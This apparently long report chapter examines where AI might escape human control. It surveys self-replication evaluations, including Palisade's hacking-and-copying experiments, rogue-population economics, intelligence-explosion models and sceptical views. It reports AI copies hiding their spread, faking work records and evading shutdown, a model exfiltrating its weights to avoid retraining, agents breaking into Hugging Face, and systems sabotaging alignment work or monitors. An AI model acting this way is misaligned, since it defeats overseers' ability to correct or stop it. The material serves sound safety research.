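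Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess engine has one of the three and a self-driving car perhaps two, and people can control both. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human* (2025), he argues that people will either lose control of systems with all three or give it away. For example, a chief executive whose rivals use such systems will have to use them too, and the systems' advice will be good so often that the executive's job will become clicking "yes, go ahead". If Aguirre is right, a single capability score is a poor guide to the danger, because developers could make systems much more intelligent without getting closer to it, or could reach it by giving more autonomy to a system they already have.

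### Objections to the copies argument

Societies already contain billions of beings with human-level intelligence, and governments keep most of them in order. Carlsmith similarly points out that beating the best individual worker isn't the same as beating the best human organisations, which will have AI of their own. Karnofsky instead asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Police forces can keep order despite being small compared with the public because most people aren't trying to overthrow the state, so the comparison with human societies holds if most AI copies are well-behaved and fails if they share a misaligned aim.

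Sharing an aim might not be enough, because the copies would also have to act together. Karnofsky assumes that they would, and suggests that they could email each other. Email would let them communicate, but cooperating is harder. Copies that each want reward for themselves are rivals, and a copy that proposes a revolt can't be sure that the developers aren't testing it. However, copies of one model can predict each other unusually well, and Carlsmith thinks they may coordinate much better than human groups do.

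The copies' similarity is also a weakness for them, since a trick that exposes one should expose the others, and developers can practise on a copy as often as they like. But the copies may also all fail in the same way at the same time. Christiano's mass failure of automation requires only that many systems respond alike to the same shock, without any conspiracy among them.

The copies would also run on hardware that people own. Cotra's footnotes use the A100, a 2020 chip that does about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Karnofsky's 317 million copies would need more than 200 million of these chips running at full capacity. Newer chips do more, but this is still an enormous amount of equipment, most of it in large buildings that need a great deal of electricity. Karnofsky accepts that if the threat became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers,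 but he replies that the copies would avoid making it obvious. They could recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, or fake their work records so that a company believed its machines were earning money for it. Each of these schemes would have to stay secret while it grew, which would be hard for systems no cleverer than the people looking for them.

The objection weakens as people come to depend on the copies. A company that has run them for a week can turn them off and lose only a week's work. After ten years, hospitals, banks and food suppliers might stop working without them, and a government could hesitate to order a shutdown even if it knew exactly where the servers were.

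## From 2023: AI that can copy and sustain itself

People who own the computers that run copies of an AI can switch the copies off, at least until they depend on them too much to risk it. In 2023, evaluators began testing for skills that would remove this option. An AI system that could copy itself to new computers, pay for them and keep itself running would no longer need its developer.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was formerly called ARC Evals, named these skills "autonomous replication and adaptation". In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Chan and Miles (2023) use "adaptation" for the ability to deal with new challenges "in the wild". They warn that once a system has these abilities, limiting what else it can do may become much harder. A developer knows which tools and how much computing power a model has in the laboratory, but nobody would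 know this about an escaped copy.

Escaped copies would also be hard to remove. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that a spreading agent can't be contained at a single point, because people would have to disable every copy.

Replication also suited evaluators because they could test it in parts. Nobody can safely test whether an AI system could take over the world, but evaluators can give it a series of errands and see which ones it completes. To survive without its developer, a system would have to:

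- obtain money and computing power, which may mean passing a bank's identity checks;
- get hold of a copy of its own weights;
- install and start a working copy on another computer;
- keep that copy running when people try to remove it;
- deal with obstacles that nobody prepared it for.

A system that can do only some of these things would soon get stuck. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that ARC Evals considered an agent capable of autonomous replication and adaptation only if it could complete almost all of ARC Evals' test tasks.

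### The first tests

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals tested early versions and found them ineffective at replicating on their own. For the report published that December, Chan and Miles's team built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks, ranging from looking up a piece of text to fine-tuning a language model. Three tasks directly involved replication: setting up an open model on a rented server, building an agent around a language model, and making that agent restart by itself. The agents completed only the easiest of the 12 tasks, though they made some progress on the harder ones.

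Chan and Miles did not find this very reassuring. They thought fine-tuning could make the same models substantially better agents, even if the fine-tuning had nothing to do with replication. They also said that unless evaluators tested again during training, the tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models, which they took to mean models with roughly 100 times the effective computing power.

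### The Beijing red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and some of them tried to turn such worries into limits that governments could adopt. The signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. One of their red lines, "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", rules out any AI system that could copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The full wording, given in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’*, covers both making exact copies and creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

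This combines two different dangers: that AI systems could become more numerous by copying themselves, and that they could build more capable successors. A system might be able to do one without the other. The scientists presumably put them together because both could happen without anyone's permission.

The wording also concerns what a system is able to do, so a developer could cross the line by building a model that could copy itself unaided, even if the model never tried. Later in 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* asked developers to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross such lines. The World Economic Forum (2025) listed unauthorised self-replication as an example of behaviour that red lines should forbid.

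### The Fudan claims

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI agents could already replicate themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). The agents were built on two freely downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. The researchers said the agents could also use this ability to avoid being shut down and to create a chain of further copies. They warned that this might end in an uncontrolled population of AIs that colluded against people.

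The group's next paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), notes that METR had tested the skills separately, whereas the Fudan researchers had an agent carry out the whole process of copying itself. It also notes that METR's framework did not require a model to steal its own weights or otherwise escape its developer. In the 2025 tests, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models of the time, succeeded in 70% of attempts.

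An end-to-end test is better evidence than a set of separate ones because it shows that an agent can combine the steps. But the Fudan test covered only a small part of what an agent would have to do to survive. Air and colleagues note that the agent had direct access to the target computer from the start, so it did not have to find one, pay for it or break into it. Copying a large file and starting a program are ordinary tasks for a coding agent. Whether this crossed the Beijing line depends on whether lending an agent a computer counts as "human assistance". If it does, the experiments showed a useful component of replication in surprisingly weak models, and the claim in the 2024 title is too strong.

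### RepliBench and the rise from 5% to 60%

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of 20 families of tasks. The tasks cover obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, installing the model on new computers and staying there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. However, this measure gives a model credit if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, so a 7% chance of success on each independent try gives it about a 52% chance of getting credit.

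The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks results over time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The institute nevertheless thought that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real system would have to complete several of them in sequence without anyone noticing. If replication had four stages and a model had a 60% chance of passing each one, it would pass all four about 13% of the time. The model could try again, but a real bank that rejects a false identity may also report it. Even the best models struggled with the last stages, installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

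### Whole chains in 2026

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research reported an experiment that combined breaking into a computer with copying a model onto it. They told each agent to attack a deliberately vulnerable server, then install a working AI model there, along with the software that lets the model act. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

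| Model attacking the server | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
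| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The 81% needs two qualifications. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model's instead, and only the Qwen models replicated themselves. The figure also excludes refusals. That is sensible for measuring ability, since people can often train or talk a model out of refusing, but it hides that GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

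In another experiment, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a computer in Canada. Over the next 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next machine. No human stepped in until the researchers ended the experiment. The model is small enough to run on a single data-centre chip.

But the researchers had rented every machine, made sure it had suitable chips and told the agent where to find it. Each machine had one fairly easy weakness and none of the defences a company would normally have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding computers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough. They did not test whether an agent could do this, but their experiment still comes much closer to a complete act of replication than RepliBench's separate tasks did.

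They also measured ability rather than propensity, since the agents were following orders. Evidence about what models do without such orders is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to suitable computers. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Both studies used situations designed to provoke such behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by the end of 2025.

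### What a rogue population would need

An agent that copies itself once is still far from a self-supporting population. In November 2024, METR described a "rogue replication" threat model, which treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. Such agents need enough income to pay for their computers, or a way to use other people's without paying.

Chip rental prices from Air and colleagues give a rough idea of the income a model would need to cover its own rental. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one A100 chip, which costs $1–2 an hour, or about $9,000–18,000 for a year of running continuously. Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100 chips, which cost $5–8 an hour for the pair, or about $44,000–70,000 a year.

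| Copies running all year | Rent for the smaller model | Rent for the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,000–18,000 | $44,000–70,000 |
| 1,000 | $9–18 million | $44–70 million |
| 100,000 | $0.9–1.8 billion | $4.4–7 billion |

A competent freelance programmer could earn enough to cover the rent for one copy of the smaller model. If a copy earned twice its rent, it could pay for a second copy, and the number of copies would grow as long as each kept earning that much.

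The weak part of the calculation is the income. Anyone can download the same Qwen model and rent the same chip, so customers have no reason to pay a rogue copy much more than $1–2 an hour for its work. Honest work would barely cover the rent. Fraud and theft might pay better, but they attract police attention, and thousands of copies would be competing for the same victims. A more capable model could earn more, but it would probably need more chips. The calculation also assumes that cloud companies would keep renting to the copies, even though a hundred thousand A100s is a very large order for a customer with a false identity.

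An AI running on stolen computers would pay no rent, but its population would grow only if each copy made, on average, more than one working copy before somebody removed it. Air and colleagues found that a successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a 2024 estimate that companies typically take 10 days to detect an intruder. If failures took as long as successes, a copy working nonstop for 10 days could make 240 to 480 attempts. Even a 6% success rate would give 14 to 29 new copies. But that many attempts would require hundreds of reachable computers with the right chips, and each copy's attempts would leave fewer targets for the others. At the same success rate, the copies could spread widely or stop at a handful, depending on how many suitable machines exist.

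### Does replication mean loss of control?

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), a forerunner of the International AI Safety Report, lists autonomous replication among the abilities that could disproportionately raise the risk of losing control. But it notes that computer viruses have long been able to spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without causing the internet to collapse. Permanently losing control of some AI systems would therefore not necessarily be catastrophic.

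This is a good objection to the idea that replication alone is enough for disaster. A computer virus that nobody can fully eradicate is outside human control in a narrow sense, yet people keep using their computers and can usually clean an infected one. A few surviving copies of a mediocre AI agent might be a similar nuisance. AI may even be easier to fight than a virus, because a virus is tiny and runs on almost any computer, while the larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs specialised chips.

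The usual reply is that an AI agent can change its behaviour when people respond. A conventional virus has only the methods its programmer gave it, and defenders can often stop it by fixing the weakness it uses. In the Palisade experiment, the agent worked out how to attack each new machine. A better agent might find new weaknesses, earn money, hire people or move before defenders arrived. Air and colleagues conclude that once such an agent is spreading there is "no single off switch". It would be harder to stop than an ordinary virus, though existing viruses have no single off switch either.

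The reply depends on adaptation, which replication alone does not provide. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that copying a weight file is exact, so a population that spreads this way has no inherited variation and cannot evolve as living things do. He also had tiny language models write the code to train their own successors. The simplest had about 1.2 million parameters and could only reproduce, and the experiment supplied the computer and everything else it needed. Replication evidently takes almost no general intelligence when the environment is helpful enough. A large model could adapt in other ways, by keeping notes or retraining itself, but Hintze found that it is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring.

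Hintze also expects the covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect, because training, storing and running it takes so much computing power. Air and colleagues are less confident. They accept that a large file transfer and unusual chip use leave traces, but companies routinely move models for legitimate reasons, and the agents in their study used several ways of moving them. The views differ partly because Air and colleagues used fairly small models. As small models improve, more capable models could spread while leaving fainter traces.

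More than 100 people from research, industry, government and civil society met in Singapore in May 2026 to work out priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document treats the Fudan, RepliBench and Palisade results as early evidence about component abilities, and says they do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. That seems right, since no agent in these experiments had to support itself for months while a determined team tried to delete it. The participants were still worried about self-sustaining agents. They cited public projects in which agents already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and noted that people might release such agents on purpose, in which case the agents would not have to escape.

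## From 2024: AI that does AI research better than people

An AI system that does AI research can make a better system, rather than just more copies of itself, and the better system may then do better research. This is the runaway improvement that Good predicted. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a timetable for it in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought automated researchers could make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less, and he expected superintelligence by the end of the 2020s.

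Some experts think people could lose control of AI once it is better than humans at AI research, even if it is still poor at many other jobs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. It concentrates on software because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

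### From assistance to full automation

The feedback loop starts well before AI can do the whole job.

1. Researchers hand parts of their work, such as writing code, to an AI system, and so get more done.
2. They build a better system sooner than they otherwise would have, and hand it more of the work.
3. As AI takes over more of the work, each improvement in AI speeds up a larger share of it. Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but the engineers still did most of the designing.
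4. At full research automation, AI does all of it. The size of the research workforce then depends on how many computers a company has and how efficiently its software uses them. If the software needs half as much computation per researcher, the company can run twice as many researchers.
5. The larger workforce looks for the next improvement. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than improvements become harder to find.

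The AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that allowed up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Like Karnofsky's count of copies, the estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much computing power to run as today's.

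People often call this loop "recursive self-improvement", but they disagree about how much of the loop must be in place for the term to apply. METR (2026) notes that some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous research or for feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate. Experts can therefore disagree about whether it has already begun or is years away because they define it differently.

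### Returns to research effort

Even full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion. That depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is roughly how many times software quality doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. After full automation, doubling software quality also doubles research effort, because the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers or equivalently better ones. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

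Chan and colleagues write this as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is software quality, E is research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once E grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if λ is greater than β, so r is λ/β.

The table shows this in months, with β set at 1 and assuming that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is how long training efficiency has recently taken to double. Nine doublings make software 512 times better.

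| r | Second doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.5 months | 24 months | 107 months | Never |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 41 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 3.9 months | 6 weeks | 25 months | 31 months |
| 1.4 | 3.4 months | 2 weeks | 17 months | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 2.4 months | 1 day | 10 months | 9 months |

Chan and colleagues use estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Averaging across the areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, very close to the row for 1.4. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If nothing else gets in the way, progress becomes ten times faster within about 1.5 years, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

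The bottom row also shows that this model can't hold for long. If r stays above 1, the doublings become so short that infinitely many fit into a finite time. In reality, some problems have to be solved in order, computers can only run so fast, and r must eventually fall below 1. The model can support a claim about a burst of progress, but it is little help in estimating where the burst would stop.

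### What could slow the loop

**Diminishing returns.** In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that science already improves its own tools, yet needs ever more effort to advance at the same rate. He was right that research gets harder. Chip design, farming and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to sustain progress. But that doesn't show that r is below 1, because better AI software would directly enlarge an automated workforce, while scientific discoveries don't automatically produce more scientists.

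The direct evidence that r is above 1 is weak. The 90% credible intervals for the three areas are 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21, so two of them include values at which progress fades. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort partly by counting people who published papers, which is a rough guide to work inside companies. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the progress they credit to better software may have come from more computing power. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, so r could be higher.

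**Computing power.** Researchers need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, most of them economists, cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Millions of automated researchers might therefore spend much of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined whether researchers can replace experiments with more thinking, but the data were inconclusive. A software explosion is probably impossible if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, but it remains possible if small experiments predict what will work at large scale. Researchers have already made some good predictions from very small models, though some software improvements help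 much more at large scale and would help little without more chips.

**Data.** The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by letting models try problems and learn from whether their answers work. This method suits AI research well, because an agent can change some code and quickly measure the result, but it is less suited to biology, where experiments can go no faster than the living cells they study. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could become superhuman at coding and mathematics while improving much more slowly at work whose results are hard to check.

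**Hard-to-automate tasks.** If AI makes 90% of research 100 times faster and people do the other 10% at their usual speed, the whole job becomes only about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than ten times faster. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that AI writes so much code at the company that human review has become a bottleneck. A theoretical model by Davidson and colleagues suggests that an explosion could still happen if automation spread quickly enough through both software and hardware research. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

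**Slow training runs.** A large training run can take three months or more. A company that trained every new model from scratch could produce only about four generations a year, however quickly its researchers thought of improvements. The two-week doublings in the table would need another method. Developers can keep improving an existing model, or find ways to reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either would help, and there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

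These frictions make a brief or uneven acceleration more plausible than a smooth rise through the levels in the table. On present evidence, none of them rules out an explosion, and some may weaken as AI gets better at dealing with them.

### From fast progress to lost control

Faster AI progress makes mistakes harder to catch. If progress became ten times faster, AI would advance during a two-month safety test by as much as it now does in 20 months. By the time developers got the results, they might already be using much more capable models.

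The people checking the research would also be less involved in doing it. Chan and colleagues argue that researchers who leave the work to AI lose both the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. If human review is the slowest part of the process, companies also face commercial pressure to do less of it, because reviewing less lets them move faster and their rivals may do it first.

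At Anthropic, AI already does most of the checking. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the company's figures for August 2026, when about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. Using AI to choose what people read is sensible, since no human staff could read everything that 30,000 agents write, but it works only if the monitors pick the right transcripts.

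Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. A monitor weaker than the system it watches may misinterpret what it observes or fail to interpret it at all, and one of equal ability may share the system's blind spots or, at worst, its aims. OpenAI also acknowledges that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

The loop adds a danger that other uses of AI don't have, because a misaligned system could help make its successor. It could choose the training data, write the tests, or deliberately do alignment research badly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments or poison the training of later models. A flaw could also spread without deliberate sabotage. If each generation passes on the intended aims with 98% reliability and nobody repairs the failures, the chance that the aims are still intact after 20 generations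 is about 67%. At today's pace people would have years to find the damage, but during an intelligence explosion they might have months.

The 67% figure holds only if nobody repairs the failures. Better AI could also be better at finding flaws in its successors, and reliability would then rise with each generation. Anthropic considers it possible that its models might discover new solutions to the alignment problem, but also that the rare misalignment in today's models might compound until people lose control.

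Acceleration alone therefore doesn't establish loss of control. A company whose systems accept correction could make ten years of progress in one and still be able to stop. Its systems would also be running on its own computers, so stopping them would be easier than hunting down escaped copies. OpenAI showed in the summer of 2026 that a developer can still interrupt this kind of research. It says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But a company can restrict one model without slowing its research much. When OpenAI later restricted work on its Astra model, researchers moved much of the spare computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the reduction in the following week.

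Faster AI research might also fail to produce the abilities needed for a takeover. A system that was superhuman at algorithms but mediocre at strategy and persuasion would still need people for many things. It might be an excellent hacker, though, since coding is one of the skills most likely to improve first.

### Where the danger point falls

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, divides the path into four milestones.

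- A superhuman coder does all the coding involved in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all the intellectual work of AI research, including the choice of what to try.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is far better at AI research than the best human.
- Artificial superintelligence is far better than the best human at every cognitive task.

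In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain passes all four milestones in 2027. People are still in charge when it has superhuman coders. Control becomes doubtful with Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher that runs as 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. The company finds evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. In one ending, the company continues anyway, and Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. In the other, the company pulls back, and people regain control in time. So the danger point in *AI 2027* is around the second milestone, but the loss of control isn't irreversible until the systems are close to superintelligence.

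In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) instead define the danger as an "intelligence recursion", or AI research that runs with no people in the loop. Their example is an AI that does world-class research 100 times as fast as a human. Ten thousand copies would do as much thinking as a million researchers, and people could not follow their work. They expect states to fear a rival's recursion enough to threaten to sabotage it.

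A company could cross one of these two lines without crossing the other. It could have a superhuman AI researcher and still require people to approve every training run, which would cross the line in *AI 2027* without starting recursive self-improvement. Or it could let fairly mediocre systems do research without human approval, and waste a great deal of computing power. The danger is greatest when a company has a superhuman researcher and also lets it work without human approval.

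Someone who thinks only superintelligence can escape control can still worry about research automation. Daniel, the hypothetical expert who expected superintelligence in 2040, could keep the same danger point but expect AI to reach it many years earlier. He might also see the start of full automation as the last point at which people could comfortably decide whether to continue. Many experts who warn about automated research seem to mean something like this, so their warnings are as much about timing as about the level at which control fails.

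### What the companies report

Outsiders depend almost entirely on the companies for information about research automation. All the figures below are self-reported.

| Measure | Earlier figure | 2026 figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May) | Counts lines, whatever they are worth |
| Lines merged per Anthropic engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1 | 8 (second quarter) | Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain |
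| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | Claude models made the ratings |
| How often Claude's next research step beat the human's | 51% (November 2025 model) | 64% (April model) | Covers only moments when the human's choice had room for improvement |
| OpenAI agents' workdays per human workday in research | Below 1 (before June) | 3.1 (mid-August) | Counts running time, whatever it achieves |

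Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is the second-highest level on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation. At the highest level, an AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution to use without human involvement. Anthropic found no such work in August. To build the index, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did them, and a separate Claude model gave the ratings.

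The comparison of research steps is the most relevant to full automation, because choosing what to try next is the part of the work that people still do better. It is also easy to misread, because when Anthropic repeated the test on moments where the human had chosen well, Claude's suggestion won only about 20% of the time.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, a person still had to step in at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

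These figures show that AI now does much of the labour of AI research at both companies, but not how much faster AI itself is improving.

### Has progress started to accelerate?

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. It estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take a staff productivity gain roughly ten times the one it had observed, according to a passage quoted in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

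Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, strongly disagrees with that estimate. Ten times a fourfold gain would be about 40-fold, but Redwood argues in a post that making staff work about five times faster would be enough to double the pace of progress. If Redwood is right, a real fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to a doubling. The post's title suggests that the fourfold figure is doubtful.

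Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, progress keeps accelerating this way only if the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

1. The return to research is about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year.
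2. The response of the index to better software is about 6.5.
3. The last number is the gain in research productivity from one extra point on the index. Nobody has measured it well, but it would have to be at least 0.15, or 15%.

They then roughly estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools gave engineers no clear benefit. If engineers are now four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%. That is below the threshold, and the true gain is probably smaller, because the fourfold figure is probably too high.

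But that 9% is an average, and the latest points may have added more than the early ones. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. If the true gain over those eight points was only twofold, each would have added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. In their METR note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

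Benjamin Todd reached a similar view of the present in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found in interviews that AI researchers are divided over whether an explosion will happen at all.

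The companies could narrow the disagreement by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, because r is hard to estimate without those figures. They could also test the gain directly by giving some teams a newer model and others an older one, then comparing how much each team improves the company's systems.

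## 2019 to 2026: the case that no capability level makes AI uncontrollable

Bostrom, Karnofsky, Kokotajlo and the scientists who signed the Beijing statement put the danger point at different levels of ability, but all of them think there is one. Another group of researchers and executives doubt it. People often lump this group together as sceptics, although its members make three different claims:

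- present methods will never produce a dangerous system;
- even a very capable AI would have no drive to escape or dominate;
- control depends on how people design AI, what they permit it to do and which institutions supervise it, so no level of ability removes control by itself.

Someone can hold one of these claims and reject the others. Yann LeCun expects present methods to fall short and also denies that AI would want to dominate anyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument on permissions and institutions, and they accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely.

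### Present methods may never get there

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025. He thinks large language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text, lack a working model of the physical world and can't really plan. In talks in 2023, he also argued that their errors compound, because they write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, then an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1 in 1,000, a 1,000-token answer is right about 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time.

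The formula is correct, but the assumption that the model can't recover from an error has held up poorly. An agent may produce 500,000 tokens on a day-long task. To finish without an error even half the time, it would need an error rate of about one in 720,000 tokens. Agents with far higher error rates still complete long programming tasks, because they run the code, see that it fails and fix it.

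Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, made a broader version of the claim on a podcast in January 2026. He complained about a "doomer narrative" and said no researcher had a reasonable ability to create "God AI", by which he meant a system that understands everything supremely well, from human language to proteins. But hardly anyone who worries about losing control thinks it would take a system like that, and Christiano and Carlsmith were worried about much less capable systems.

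In *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026), the philosopher Gus Skorburg says companies release language-model agents whose reliability lags far behind their abilities, whereas Waymo spent over a decade making its cars reliable before it opened a fully driverless taxi service. He thinks the agents' unreliability protects people from a sudden AI takeover for now, though he doesn't expect that to last. The protection seems real against a takeover that needs many steps in a row to go undetected, but it is weaker against a single damaging attack, since an agent that fails nine times can succeed on the tenth. Egan reports in *Godfather of AI* that Hinton made this point at a conference in August 2026, saying that defenders have to succeed every time because an attacker has to succeed only once.

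LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, through methods other than language models. Someone who accepts only his case against language models should therefore expect AI to reach the danger point later, but has no reason to place that point at a different capability level. Chollet's doubts about runaway self-improvement also affect only the expected timing.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

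The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun make a short case for this claim in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because the two evolved together in a social species, but that intelligence by itself doesn't produce the drive, "any more than horns do". LeCun often adds that orangutans are nearly as intelligent as people but live mostly alone and don't want to dominate anyone.

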